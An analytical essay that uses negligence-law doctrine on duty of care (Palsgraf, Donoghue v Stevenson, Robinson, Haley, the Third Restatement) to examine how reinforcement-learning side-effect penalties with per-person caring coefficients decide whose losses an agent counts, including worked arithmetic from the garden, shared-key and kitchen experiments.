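# Whom Negligence Law Protects, and What It Implies for an AI Agent's Side-Effect Penalty

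## Negligence law and side-effect penalties: the background

Negligence is the part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that deals with injuries caused by carelessness. Someone harmed because another person failed to take reasonable care can sue for compensation, and most claims over road accidents, medical errors and falls on broken stairs are negligence claims. But courts have never let everyone who suffers a loss from a careless act recover, and much of negligence law consists of rules about who can.

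Side-effect penalties come from the design of artificial agents. In reinforcement learning, a designer trains an agent by giving it a numerical reward, and the agent learns whatever behaviour earns the most. Rewards tend to be incomplete. If the reward covers only fetching the coffee, a robot loses no reward by breaking a vase on the way. A side-effect penalty lowers the reward when the agent's actions leave others worse off, and its designer has to decide who those others are. Judges have worked on a similar question for well over a century, in cases more varied than a designer is likely to imagine, so their rules are a natural place to look. But they made those rules for a different purpose, and some parts suit a side-effect penalty better than others.

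### The elements of a negligence claim

American courts usually list four elements that the plaintiff, the injured person who sues, must prove: duty, breach, causation and damages. CALI's *Introduction to Negligence*, a chapter in a free casebook for law students, explains that some courts split causation in two, making five elements. The American Law Institute also uses a five-part list in its Third Restatement of Torts (2010), a summary of the law that state courts may follow or ignore.

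An Iowa case shows the five parts separately. Steenson (2011), in *Minnesota Negligence Law and the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, recounts how the owners of a trampoline took it apart and left the top unsecured. A few weeks later the wind blew it onto a gravel road, and a minister driving between two of his churches swerved to avoid it, lost control of his car and was hurt. To win, he had to establish:

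- **Duty.** The owners had a duty of care to him, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure him or the class of people he belonged to.
- **Breach.** Leaving the top loose fell short of reasonable care. The Restatement directs attention to how likely and how severe the foreseeable harm was, and to the burden of preventing it. Teachers often compress this into an inequality, which Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* writes as B < P×L: the defendant was careless if the skipped precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm times its size.
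- **Factual cause.** The accident would not have happened if the owners had tied the top down.
- **Scope of liability**, which older cases call proximate cause. The harm came from one of the risks that made the conduct careless in the first place. A car crash plausibly qualifies when the carelessness lay in leaving a large object where the wind could take it.
- **Injury.** He suffered harm of a kind that the law recognises.

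The judge decides duty as a question of law. The jury decides breach unless reasonable people could not differ about it, and it generally decides both parts of causation too. Gould (2022), for instance, describes proximate cause as generally a factual question for jurors. For injury, the jury decides whether the plaintiff suffered any harm, and the court decides whether that kind of harm counts as an injury.

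CALI's *Negligence*, the casebook's chapter on duty, explains the division between judge and jury by their experience. Judges see many similar accidents and can frame a rule for the whole category, while a juror may hear only one case and applies common sense to its facts. The division is less clear in practice. Steenson (2023), in *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*, describes a Texas suit by a visitor who was assaulted and robbed at an apartment complex. The trial judge held a two-day hearing, with rival experts, before ruling that the owner owed the visitor no duty. Justice Willett of the Texas Supreme Court agreed with the result but complained that a judge who weighs the same factors as the jury is deciding negligence under the name of duty. In the Iowa case, the trial judge also dismissed the minister's claim at the duty stage, because the accident was unforeseeable. The Iowa Supreme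 Court then adopted the Restatement's position, which moves foreseeability out of duty and into breach.

### Why duty is the element about "whom"

Breach concerns the defendant's conduct, and the two causal elements concern the path from that conduct to the harm. Duty is the only element under which a court directly asks whether the plaintiff belongs to a class of people to whom the defendant owed care.

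Courts have disagreed about whom an employer's duty of care protects in take-home asbestos cases. In these cases, an employer lets workers go home with asbestos fibres on their clothes, and a spouse who does the laundry falls ill. The careless conduct and the disease are much the same from case to case, and the parties dispute whether the employer's duty extends beyond its workers to their households. Tennessee's highest court recognized such a duty in 2008. Delaware's rejected it in 2009, then overruled itself in 2018 for household members who regularly wash the clothes. The Arizona Supreme Court found no duty in 2018.

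A court may find no duty of care even when the harm was foreseeable. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a construction worker's wife claimed that his employer's carelessness had brought COVID-19 into their home. According to Justia's summary, the California Supreme Court held that the state's workers' compensation scheme did not bar her suit, but that employers owe employees' households no duty to prevent the spread of the virus. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that the court accepted that such infections were foreseeable but denied the duty on policy grounds, including the intolerable burden it would place on employers.

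Courts also use duty to limit the kinds of loss a plaintiff can recover for. The UK Supreme Court's *Khan (Respondent) v Meadows (Appellant)* (2021) sets out six questions for a negligence claim, and the second is which risks of harm the defendant had a duty to guard against. A doctor had left Ms Meadows believing that she did not carry the gene for haemophilia. Her son was born with both haemophilia and autism. She recovered the extra costs of the haemophilia but nothing for the autism, according to Gatehouse Law's *What is the scope of duty in clinical and other professional negligence*. A defendant's duty to a person can therefore cover one loss but not another, and a penalty that copied the law would need to make the same distinction.

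Scope of liability, like duty, can limit who recovers. Even if a court holds that the defendant owed a duty to everyone, an unlikely plaintiff can still lose on scope of liability, which is largely for a jury to decide.

### The penalty

The penalty studied here comes from *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022). In its setting, one learning agent acts alone until it reaches an end state. Other agents, who may be people, then act in the world it leaves, following fixed habits that the learning agent can't change or bargain over. The paper's example is a kitchen that several students share.

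Value functions measure what the learning agent leaves behind. A value function assigns each state of the world a number for how well a given person can expect to do from there. Formally, this is the expected sum of that person's future rewards, with later rewards discounted, and it depends on the person's abilities and needs. In one kitchen test, the learning agent's cooking contaminates the room with peanut, and the next cook is allergic. An agent that considered only its own return to cook took one step to clean up, and the allergic cook could not use the kitchen at all. An agent that used the next cook's value function took two steps and disinfected the kitchen.

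When the learning agent reaches the end state, it receives (this is the paper's Equation 5):

α₁·r₁ + γ · Σᵢ αᵢ · Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ) · Vᵢⱼ(s′)

The term r₁ is the agent's own reward and s′ is the end state. Vᵢⱼ is the j-th guess at person i's value function, and P(Vᵢⱼ) is the probability that the guess is right. The discount factor γ makes later rewards worth less. Before the end state, the agent gets only α₁·r₁. The weights αᵢ, which the paper calls "caring coefficients", set how much each person's prospects count, so a person with weight 0 drops out of the sum.

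Equation 5 also pays the agent for making people better off, so it is more than a penalty. Equation 4 in the same paper removes that incentive by replacing each V(s′) with

min(V(s′), V(s₀))

where s₀ is the state in which the agent started. Since min(V(s′), V(s₀)) equals V(s₀) − max(0, V(s₀) − V(s′)), and V(s₀) is fixed before the agent does anything, what is left for the agent to influence is the loss. A test with six players and one doll brings out the difference. Rewarded for everyone's expected value, the agent leaves the doll close to most of the players. Under Equation 4 it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make things worse for player 6. Equation 4 uses a single shared weight, however, and so cannot treat people differently.

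### The garden experiment

The paper shows the effect of separate weights in a small grid world. Three agents must get from a starting point to an exit, one after another, and each loses 1 per step. The shortest path crosses a garden that belongs to agent 2, who loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. Agent 1, the learning agent, gives itself and agent 3 a weight of 1. The experimenters apply Equation 5 and vary only the weight on agent 2.

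With weight 0, agent 1 walks across the garden. With weight 1 it takes the longer path around. With weight 10 it builds a fence, at a cost of 50 to itself, and the fence forces agent 3 to take the longer path as well.

Simple arithmetic explains these switches. Let d be the number of extra steps in the detour. Going around is worth it when 20 times the owner's weight exceeds d. The fence stops agent 3, who would otherwise cross. That saves the owner another 20, but agent 1 loses 50 and agent 3 takes d extra steps. Leaving discounting aside, the fence is worth building once 20 times the owner's weight exceeds 50 + d, which requires a weight somewhere above 2.5. At weight 10, the owner's 20 counts as 200. Agent 3 ends up worse off even though nobody lowered its weight, because in a plain sum one person's gain can outweigh another's loss.

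The 2021 preprint of *Be Considerate* gives exact switching points for a second experiment. Two agents work at the same time and share one key, which the acting agent can take away with it.

| Weight on the second agent | Acting agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 |
| between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 |
| above 1 | −33 | −25 |

The acting agent loses 1 by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so a weight of one ninetieth is enough to make it return the key. Above a weight of 1, the acting agent lets the other use the key first, giving up 8 so that the other gains 8, and the total does not improve. In this example, nearly all the benefit comes from raising the weight above zero. One toy world is weak evidence that this holds more widely. If it does, deciding who counts, which courts do under the heading of duty, matters more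 than finely adjusting the weights.

### Joining the two formulas, and where the law could enter

To compare the penalty with tort law, it helps to have separate weights and a rule that counts only losses. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer each on its own and do not combine them. The combination below is a new step taken here, and no experiment stands behind it:

α₁·r₁ + γ · Σᵢ αᵢ · Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ) · min(Vᵢⱼ(s′), Vᵢⱼ(s₀)), with the sum running over everyone except the agent itself

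Under this formula, agent 1 no longer puts up the fence. If the owner's value at the start already allows for agent 3 crossing the garden, then stopping agent 3 raises the owner above the baseline, which earns nothing, and makes agent 3 take extra steps, which the formula penalises. Agent 1 would go around the garden whether the weight was 1 or 10. It would still avoid harming the owner itself, but no weight would make it protect the owner from others.

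A designer has four choices to make in this formula, and a different group of legal rules bears on each.

| Choice | Place in the formula | Legal rules that could set it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is counted | whose αᵢ is above zero | foreseeability tests; rules on trespassers |
| With what weight | the size of αᵢ | special relationships; the illegality defence |
| Against which baseline | V(s₀) | the line between causing harm and failing to help |
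| For which losses | what goes into each Vᵢⱼ | limits on pure economic loss and emotional harm |

The table omits breach because the agent's own optimisation already makes roughly the comparison that breach requires. Agent 1 compares the steps of the detour with the owner's 20, much as B < P×L compares a burden with an expected loss. A weight of 1 gives about the care that the inequality demands, a weight of 0 corresponds to having no duty, and a weight of 10 demands far more than reasonable care. The analogy is approximate because the Restatement treats likelihood, severity and burden as factors to consider and does not reduce them to a sum.

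The formula puts few limits on these choices. The preprint would extend consideration to climate and waterways, which cannot sue. The formula also allows negative weights, and the preprint warns that someone could use one to make others worse off on purpose. Tort law may refuse a person protection, which amounts to a weight of zero, but it does not reward anyone for hurting them.

The paper leaves the choice of weights open and acknowledges that suitable values may be hard to find. One difficulty is that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. A weight of 10 on the garden's owner might mean that the owner matters ten times as much, or only that the owner's losses were recorded in units ten times too large. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper on agents that plan with explicit goals, points out another ambiguity in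 its own weights, which can represent either the probability that a person will turn up with a certain goal or the importance of that goal. Equation 5 keeps the two separate, with probability in P and importance in αᵢ. A designer who borrows from tort law should do the same, because being unlikely to be present and having no claim to care are different reasons for leaving a person out.

The preprint also does not attempt to work out how an agent would obtain realistic value functions for real people. It acknowledges that agents can seldom take turns in the real world, though a household robot working while the residents are out comes close.

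### Designing a penalty is not assigning liability

None of this settles who pays when an AI system injures someone. Liability falls on people and companies, and a court decides it after the injury, based on the plaintiff's claim and the evidence. If the claim succeeds, the court orders the defendant to pay damages. A designer, by contrast, sets a side-effect penalty before the agent acts. The penalty lowers the agent's reward in training, which changes its later behavior but does not compensate anyone it injures.

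A person's weight in the penalty can therefore differ from their protection under negligence law. A company that trained its robot with weight 0 on the garden's owner could still be liable to the owner for damage to the flower beds. A designer could also give a worker's family full weight in the penalty even though, after *Kuciemba*, the family could not sue a California employer for negligence over the virus the worker brought home.

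Some of a court's reasons for refusing to find a duty concern the role of courts and not the people harmed, which limits what a designer can infer from the refusal. When Delaware's highest court declined to adopt the Third Restatement's approach to duty in its 2009 asbestos case, its main example was the liability of taverns for their drunken customers, which it had always left to the legislature. Steenson calls the example a straw man, since the Restatement leaves courts free to keep such limits. Even if the Delaware judges were right about their own role, deference to a legislature is no reason to train an AI agent to ignore harm to someone who washes a worker's asbestos-covered clothes.

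## How courts use foreseeability to decide who is owed care

Courts in most common-law countries start from the idea that, before acting, a careful person considers who might get hurt. A defendant owes care to a foreseeable plaintiff, meaning someone a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have seen to be at risk. This rule can be hard to apply, as American law students usually learn from a case about a parcel of fireworks.

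### Palsgraf and its dissent

In the New York Court of Appeals' *Palsgraf v. Long Island R. Co.* (1928), two men ran for a moving train. One of them jumped aboard with a small parcel wrapped in newspaper and seemed about to fall. A guard on the train reached out to help him, another guard pushed him from behind, and the parcel dropped onto the rails. It contained fireworks, which exploded. The shock knocked over scales at the other end of the platform, and they injured Helen Palsgraf, who was waiting for a different train. She won at trial and on the first appeal, but the Court of Appeals dismissed her claim by four votes to three.

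Chief Judge Cardozo accepted that the guards might have wronged the man with the parcel. But nothing about the parcel suggested danger to someone standing so far away, so the guards had not been careless in relation to Mrs Palsgraf. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," he wrote. Mrs Palsgraf had to show a wrong to herself, not just to someone else.

Cardozo defended the rule with an example. A guard trips over what looks like a bundle of old newspapers but is really a can of dynamite. Cardozo thought it plain that the guard has not wronged a passenger at the far end of the platform. He then supposed that the guard trips instead over a suitcase that a porter has left there. The guard may now have wronged the suitcase's owner, but the distant passenger's position is unchanged, and Cardozo saw no reason for her claim to depend on whether the guard wronged someone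 else.

The rule restricts only who can sue. Cardozo agreed that a defendant can be liable without foreseeing exactly how an accident will happen. He also assumed, without deciding, that a defendant who is careless towards a plaintiff is liable for all the consequences to her, however extraordinary.

Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that carelessness wrongs the public at large. Someone who drives recklessly down Broadway does wrong even if he misses the next car by an inch. In his view, everyone therefore owes everyone else a duty not to threaten their safety unreasonably, and anyone actually hurt can sue. But Andrews accepted that a trespasser could not demand safe premises, and that under the New York law of the time an unborn child had no claim to protection from injury.

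Andrews placed the limit on liability at a later stage, proximate cause, and admitted that it was partly arbitrary: "This is not logic. It is practical politics." Under New York's rule on fires, if a railway's sparks burned down a man's house and then his neighbour's, the man could recover and the neighbour could not, although the railway had harmed both just as directly. Andrews thought a court should weigh factors such as distance, time and the number of intervening causes, as well as foreseeability. But he judged foreseeability with the explosion taken as given, whereas Cardozo considered what the guards could have foreseen before the parcel fell. Given an explosion, Andrews reasoned, injury to someone perhaps 25 or 30 feet away is no surprise.

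The two approaches often lead to the same result. Andrews borrowed an example in which a chauffeur carelessly hits a car that, unknown to him, is full of dynamite, and the noise of the explosion makes a nursemaid ten blocks away drop a baby. He expected the baby's claim to fail under his approach too, but because the injury was too remote, not because the chauffeur owed the baby no duty of care.

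Judges decide foreseeability when it is treated as a question of duty, while juries usually decide it when it is treated as a question of proximate cause. Hylton, in *New Private Law Theory and Tort Law*, reads *Palsgraf* as an attempt to make results more predictable by moving decisions from juries to judges. Prosser (1953), in *Palsgraf Revisited*, counted thirteen judges who heard the case at its various stages. Seven would at least have left Mrs Palsgraf's claim to a jury, but four of the other six sat on the highest court.

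Cardozo's test also depends on how a judge describes the risk. Mrs Palsgraf was outside the risk that a falling parcel would hit somebody, but inside the risk of injury to people on a platform when guards shove passengers onto moving trains. The court relied on roughly the first description when it refused to rehear the case in a brief later ruling, *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company* (1928), even assuming that she had stood nearer to the blast. Witt and Savige (2023), in *Foreseeability Conventions*, note that critics have complained for a century or more that almost any consequence can look foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on how one tells the story.

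### The neighbour test and what became of it

The House of Lords, then the highest court for civil cases in Britain, adopted a similar principle four years after *Palsgraf*. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a friend bought May Donoghue a bottle of ginger beer in a Scottish café. She claimed that it contained a decomposed snail and that she fell ill. Because her friend had paid, Donoghue had no contract with the café, so she sued the manufacturer. By three votes to two, the Lords held that, if her account was true, the manufacturer owed her a duty of care.

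Lord Atkin's general principle was that people must take reasonable care to avoid acts that they can foresee would be likely to injure their neighbours. He defined neighbours as "persons who are so closely and directly affected by my act" that one ought to have them in mind. The manufacturer did not know who would open which bottle, but it was enough that Mrs Donoghue belonged to an obvious class, the people who would drink the ginger beer.

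As Lord Reed recounts in the UK Supreme Court's *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), later judges tried to turn the principle into a formula. In *Anns v Merton* (1978), Lord Wilberforce proposed a two-step test. If harm was foreseeable, the court would presume a duty and then consider whether any policy reason ruled it out. The first step was easy to satisfy, and for some years the courts struggled to limit claims, especially those for purely financial loss and those against public authorities.

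*Caparo v Dickman* (1990) was part of the retreat. Lord Bridge listed three ingredients of a duty of care: the harm must be foreseeable, the parties must be in a relationship of "proximity", and it must be fair, just and reasonable to impose the duty. He added that proximity and fairness were little more than labels, too vague to be practical tests. He preferred to start from situations where courts had already recognised a duty and extend them cautiously by analogy. Lawyers nevertheless treated the three ingredients as "the Caparo test", and some courts began applying it to every negligence claim.

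In *Robinson*, plain-clothes police officers tried to arrest a suspected drug dealer on a shopping street in Huddersfield. Elizabeth Robinson, a relatively frail 76-year-old, had just walked past him and was within a yard. The suspect struggled and backed into her, and the men fell on top of her. One officer testified that he would have put off the arrest if he had seen anyone in harm's way, but he had not noticed her. The trial judge found that the risk to her was foreseeable and that the officers had been careless, but he believed that the police were immune from such claims. The Court of Appeal held that it would not be fair, just and reasonable to impose a duty, and that there was no proximity between Mrs Robinson and the officers, even though they had fallen on her.

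The Supreme Court allowed her appeal. Lord Reed, with whom two of the other four judges agreed, said that *Caparo* had not laid down a universal test. Courts should begin with established categories of duty, such as those owed by motorists to other road users, manufacturers to consumers, employers to employees and doctors to patients, without asking afresh in each case whether the duty is fair. In a new kind of case, the judge should reason by analogy with decided cases and consider fairness. Lords Mance and Hughes also found a duty but reasoned differently (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2018). As Goudkamp and Nolan (2023) observe in *Robinson v. Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police*, courts in Britain and parts of the Commonwealth had long searched for a general formula, and Lord Reed treated the search itself as a mistake.

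### Where courts draw the edge

Even within established categories, courts have had to decide how far a class like "other road users" extends. In *Bourhill v Young* (1943), a speeding motorcyclist hit a car in Edinburgh and died. Mrs Bourhill, who was eight months pregnant, was standing on the far side of a tram, roughly fifty feet away. She heard the crash without seeing it and later saw blood on the road. She sued his estate for nervous shock, saying it had led to the stillbirth of her child. The House of Lords rejected the claim because the motorcyclist owed care to people he might have run into, and she was not one of them. Lord Porter added that a driver may assume that ordinary people in the street can bear the noise and sight of an accident.

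*Haley v London Electricity Board* (1964) limited what a defendant may assume about people in the street. Workmen had dug a hole in a London pavement and laid a long-handled hammer across the way as a barrier, which was enough to warn sighted people. Mr Haley, who was blind and walking alone, missed the hammer with his white stick and tripped over it. The fall left him deaf. The lower courts ruled against him, but the House of Lords held that the board had to allow for blind pedestrians. Lord Reid relied on figures showing that about one person in 500 was blind. Many of them did not go out alone, but enough did that he considered it foreseeable that a blind person might use a particular pavement on a particular day.

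Even so small a share can matter. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one passer-by in 5,000 is a blind person walking alone and that 10,000 people pass while the hole is open. On average, two such people will pass, and the chance that none does is only about one in seven. A light fence costs little compared with the risk of injuring one of them.

Both courts considered the ordinary users of a street, but only in *Bourhill* could the defendant assume those users had ordinary resilience. The kind of injury explains part of the difference, since courts treat shock more cautiously than broken bones. The rest comes from the evidence, because Lord Reid had figures on blindness and a cheap precaution to consider. It is hard to say what a motorcyclist could do to protect people who might suffer shock from a crash, other than avoid crashing.

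Foreseeable plaintiffs also include people who are in no danger until they choose to enter it. In *Wagner v. International Railway* (1921), a passenger fell from a crowded railway car that was travelling with its doors open. His cousin, Arthur Wagner, walked back along a trestle in the dark to look for him, fell, and was hurt. The trial judge told the jury that Wagner could recover only if the conductor had invited him to go and had gone with him carrying a light. The New York Court of Appeals ordered a new trial. Cardozo, writing seven years before *Palsgraf*, said that "danger invites rescue" and held that a wrong to the person in danger is also a wrong to the rescuer. Unlike Mrs Palsgraf, who was unforeseeable although she had been on the platform the whole time, Wagner was foreseeable because people do try to rescue their relatives after an accident.

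### Taking foreseeability out of duty

Under section 7 of the American Law Institute's Third Restatement, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to use reasonable care. Courts may deny or limit that duty only for exceptional classes of cases, and they must state the principle or policy that justifies doing so. Under the section's comments, courts should not base such a ruling on foreseeability, because what was foreseeable depends on the facts of each accident. Mrs Palsgraf would probably still lose under this approach, but on scope of liability rather than duty, because exploding fireworks were not among the risks that made it careless to push a man onto a train.

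Some state courts no longer use foreseeability to decide duty, while others still do. The main survey, *The Hidden Legacy of Palsgraf* (Cardi, 2011), covers every US jurisdiction, and *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) summarises and updates its findings. Cardi found that nearly all courts considered foreseeability when deciding duty, and that they often called it the most important factor. But courts disagreed on what a defendant must foresee, splitting almost equally between those that emphasised the harm, the harm to the plaintiff, the risk, and foreseeability in general.

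The survey makes it harder to say how many states follow *Palsgraf*. Geistfeld, a torts scholar, wrote in 2021 that courts in the vast majority of states follow it and require a breach of duty towards a foreseeable plaintiff. But by Cardi's count, only about a quarter of the courts that use foreseeability emphasise it as Cardozo did, by asking whether harm to the particular plaintiff was foreseeable. Both can be true if many courts reach Cardozo's results without using his words, though the survey alone cannot show that they do.

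Courts also differ in how closely they look at the individual accident. Most judge whether the particular plaintiff's injury or risk was foreseeable. Others claim to ask only whether the conduct created a class of risk that includes the injury, but they often examine the particular facts to decide whether it does. A handful consistently consider only the general class of risk when deciding duty, and leave the specific injury to proximate cause.

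Abungu finds that little has changed since 2011, and most states still use foreseeability to decide duty. Arizona and Wisconsin had already removed it from duty by then, and Kentucky followed in 2013 and New Mexico in 2014. Courts that removed it said that judges often misused foreseeability and that such a fact-heavy question belongs with juries. Some courts that kept it have responded differently to these concerns. Vermont's highest court, for example, made clear in 2013 that the judge decides foreseeability at the duty stage.

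The Restatement widens protection through the default duty in section 7, and removing foreseeability does not widen it by itself. Arizona dropped foreseeability without adopting that general duty, so a plaintiff there must show that a special relationship or a public policy creates a duty. The family in Arizona's take-home asbestos case could show neither, so it lost, however foreseeable the illness may have been.

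### Duty to someone, or to everyone

These rules reflect a dispute about what a duty of care is. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, the leading defenders of Cardozo's view, hold that duties in tort are relational, meaning that one person owes them to another. On their account, a tort is the mistreatment of a particular person, and the lawsuit is that person's means of redress. This explains why a stranger who merely witnesses a careless act cannot sue over it, and why Mrs Palsgraf could not sue over the treatment of another passenger's parcel.

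Their opponents disagree about whether duty is relational. Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating are often grouped with those who think duty runs to everyone, but they accept that it is weakly relational. Keating has described it as holding between "representative persons", meaning people considered as drivers or pedestrians, for example, rather than as individuals. Esper and Keating mainly object that judges use duty to decide single accidents on their facts, which is the jury's job. Cardi and Michael Green, one of the drafters of the Third Restatement, go further and defend a general duty that depends on the defendant's risky conduct, not on any relation to the plaintiff.

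Goldberg and Zipursky answer that the Restatement reduces duty to little more than a list of exemptions from liability, and so abandons the question of what one person owes another. In *A New Look at Duty in Tort Law* (2012), Golanski agrees with neither side. He argues that courts can consider foreseeability when deciding duty without taking any decisions from the jury, but that duty comes from policy rather than obligation.

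Ramakrishnan (2026) attacks the relational view in *What Is a Tort?*. He agrees that tort law reflects ordinary morality but denies that a plaintiff must have been mistreated to recover. In one of his examples, a builder works next to a building that seems to belong only to Alma, who is known to hate lawsuits. The builder laboriously searches the title records and finds no other owner. He then carelessly destroys the building, and it turns out that Bessie owned part of it. Ramakrishnan thinks it clear that the builder must compensate Bessie, although she was not a foreseeable plaintiff.

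Defenders of the relational view can reply, as Ernest Weinrib has argued, that a defendant need not have foreseen danger to the plaintiff as an identified person. The builder could foresee danger to whoever owned the building, and Bessie was an owner. Ramakrishnan finds this strained, because in other settings a hidden owner does not seem to count as foreseeable. A developer who plans to blast a house down needs the consent of the owner she can identify, but she is not to blame for failing to get consent from an owner whom no reasonable search would find.

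In another of his examples, a general description does not solve the problem. A factory owner pollutes the air and damages a neighbouring plot of land. He has excellent but mistaken evidence that whoever owns the plot is a large shareholder who has happily agreed to the pollution. He has been careless towards other people nearby but, on his evidence, not towards the plot's owner, yet it seems clear that he must pay her. Relational theorists find this harder to explain. They could say that the defendant bears the risk of a mistaken belief in consent, however reasonable, but then the duty no longer depends on what a reasonable person would have thought.

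The choice of theory may affect results less than one would expect from the argument. Ramakrishnan points out that German and Italian courts, like nearly all others, refuse compensation for utterly unforeseeable injuries, although their general liability rules are not built around *Palsgraf*. Almost any legal system would have denied Mrs Palsgraf compensation. The theories give different results in unusual cases like Bessie's, which are the cases a designer is most likely to overlook.

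### A closed list or everyone by default

If a designer followed Cardozo, the side-effect penalty would give positive weight only to people whom the agent's conduct foreseeably endangers. If the designer followed Andrews or section 7, the penalty would give everyone weight by default, and the designer would need a reason to exclude anyone.

The difference between the majority's rule and Andrews's has little effect on how an agent acts, because an agent can avoid only the losses it predicts. A guard who agreed with Andrews's dissent would still have pushed the man aboard, since he didn't know about the fireworks. Andrews's rule would have mattered only afterwards, by making the railway pay.

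The difference is larger in training. In Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' formula, the agent's reward depends on the state it actually leaves behind, regardless of what it expected. Suppose the agent is learning to do the guard's job in a simulation in which parcels occasionally explode. If the sum includes Mrs Palsgraf's value function, the agent loses reward whenever the scales fall on her, and over many runs it can learn to avoid dropped parcels. If a closed list leaves her out, her injuries never reduce its reward.

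Cardozo feared that a duty to distant strangers would demand extravagant foresight in ordinary life. A side-effect penalty avoids this if it weights harms by their probability. Suppose a dropped parcel injures a distant bystander once in a million times, and the penalty for the injury is 1,000 units of reward. The average penalty per dropped parcel is then 0.001, which will hardly change the agent's behaviour.

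It is therefore better to account for foreseeability in the probability of harm than in the weights given to people. Suppose a designer leaves out everyone with less than a one-in-1,000 chance of being hurt, and the agent can save 1 unit by taking a shortcut that has a one-in-2,000 chance of causing a passer-by a loss of 100,000. The expected loss is 50, which far exceeds the saving, but the agent takes the shortcut because the cut-off excludes the passer-by. If the passer-by had full weight, the agent would count that loss and reject the shortcut. The Restatement makes a similar change when it moves foreseeability from duty to breach.

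A closed list has the advantage that people can inspect it. A designer could write one the way English courts now approach duty, starting with settled classes such as road users, patients and consumers, and extending them by analogy. The classes should be defined by role rather than by name. A garden robot would miss Bessie if it protected only the person named in the land records, but not if it protected "whoever owns this garden". Ramakrishnan finds that description artificial as moral theory, but using it has no drawback for a designer.

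Roles do not help when the agent has misleading evidence of consent, as in the factory example. If the agent sets the owner's weight to zero because she has probably agreed, it ignores the chance that she has not. It would do better to keep her weight and treat her consent as a probability. If there is a 1 per cent chance that she has not agreed, a possible loss of 5,000 still counts as 50.

Protecting everyone by default also has drawbacks. The agent needs at least a crude estimate of what strangers value, such as not being hit and keeping their property. In England, the general presumption of duty from *Anns* caused the most trouble when it reached purely financial loss and public authorities. Section 7 avoids much of that trouble by applying only to physical harm, and a default weight for strangers could start with the same limit.

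A designer who makes exceptions to the default should look at why a court made them. New York's rule on fires denied the neighbour compensation because, as Andrews put it, the line had to be drawn somewhere. That is a reason to limit what a railway pays, but not to train an agent to ignore the neighbour's house.

If a penalty covers only a closed list of people, any group the designer forgets has a weight of zero, and nothing in the agent's reward reveals the omission. A designer could easily forget blind pedestrians, as the workmen in *Haley* did. If the penalty covers everyone by default, the designer is more likely to forget an exception, which makes the agent take needless detours that its owner will probably notice. A designer who is unsure how much strangers should count could start by giving them a low weight. A very low weight was enough in the shared-key experiment, though a stranger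 with less to lose would need a higher one.

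## How an AI agent could predict whom it may harm

If a side-effect penalty gives strangers some weight by default, the agent has to treat foreseeability as an estimate. Before it acts, it must estimate how likely it is to affect each kind of person and what that person could lose. A court can rely on what a reasonable person would have expected, but a designer has to write these estimates down or have the agent learn them.

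### A probability distribution over people

The penalty formula already has a term for these estimates, P(Vᵢⱼ), which is the probability that a guess at a person's value function is right. In the simplest version of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' method, the guesses can represent several people who might come next, several theories about what one person wants, or a mixture of the two.

The formula has no separate term for whether a person is present, but a designer can account for this by adding a possible value function that represents absence and has the same value in every state. For example, if an office's night guard is off duty nine nights in ten, the designer of a cleaning robot can give this constant function a probability of 0.9 and give 0.1 to the value function of a guard who might trip over a cable. The constant function's value stays the same whatever the robot does, so the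 guard's losses count for a tenth of their full size.

The guesses also have to include people unlike the agent. Four kitchen tasks, including the peanut test, show why. Each action carries a penalty of 1, and the experimenters compared an agent that ignored the next cook, one that imagined itself returning to do the next cook's task (an approach adapted from earlier work by Krakovna and colleagues), and one that used the next cook's own value function. In each cell of the table, the first number is the extra steps the acting agent took, and the second is the extra steps the next cook needed.

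| Task | Ignores the next cook | Imagines itself as the next cook | Uses the next cook's value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, cannot finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, cannot finish | 1, cannot finish | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the Salad task, the food spoils if the agent leaves the fridge open. The two cooks have the same abilities, so the agent closes the door even if it only imagines itself as the next cook. In Cookies, both considerate agents preheat the oven, which saves the next cook two steps. In Salt, the acting agent is tall, and if it imagines only itself returning, it may put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook takes longer to reach it. In Peanut, only the agent with the allergic cook's value function goes beyond ordinary cleaning. The agent that imagines itself makes the same kind of mistake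 as the workmen in *Haley*, whose barrier was good enough for sighted people.

In these tasks the agent knew the next cook's value function with certainty, so the experiment shows what an agent does with a correct model of another person but not how it would get one. If the agent were unsure whether the next cook was allergic, it would have to weigh that cook's possible loss against the one extra step that disinfecting takes compared with cleaning. A cook who can never finish loses 1 at every step, which adds up to 50 with a discount factor of 0.98, while a cook who finishes in ten steps loses about 9. An allergic cook who is shut out therefore loses about 41 more, and the extra step is worth taking if the chance of an allergy is higher than roughly 1 in 40. If only one cook in 500 were allergic, the agent would not disinfect for a single successor, but it would if more than a dozen people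 were going to use the kitchen before anyone else disinfected it.

Without discounting, the loss to the cook who can't finish would be infinite, so even a tiny chance of an allergic cook would outweigh everything else. A designer has to limit the loss assigned to any outcome for the size of its probability to matter.

Another formula in the same paper takes the lowest value among all the guesses whose probability is above zero, however small. In the experiment with six players and one doll, the agent using this formula leaves the doll where it is least inconvenient for the player who has to go furthest. A visitor with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing would count as much as one who is certain to come. The designer's decision about whom to give a probability of zero then becomes a yes-or-no test much like Cardozo's.

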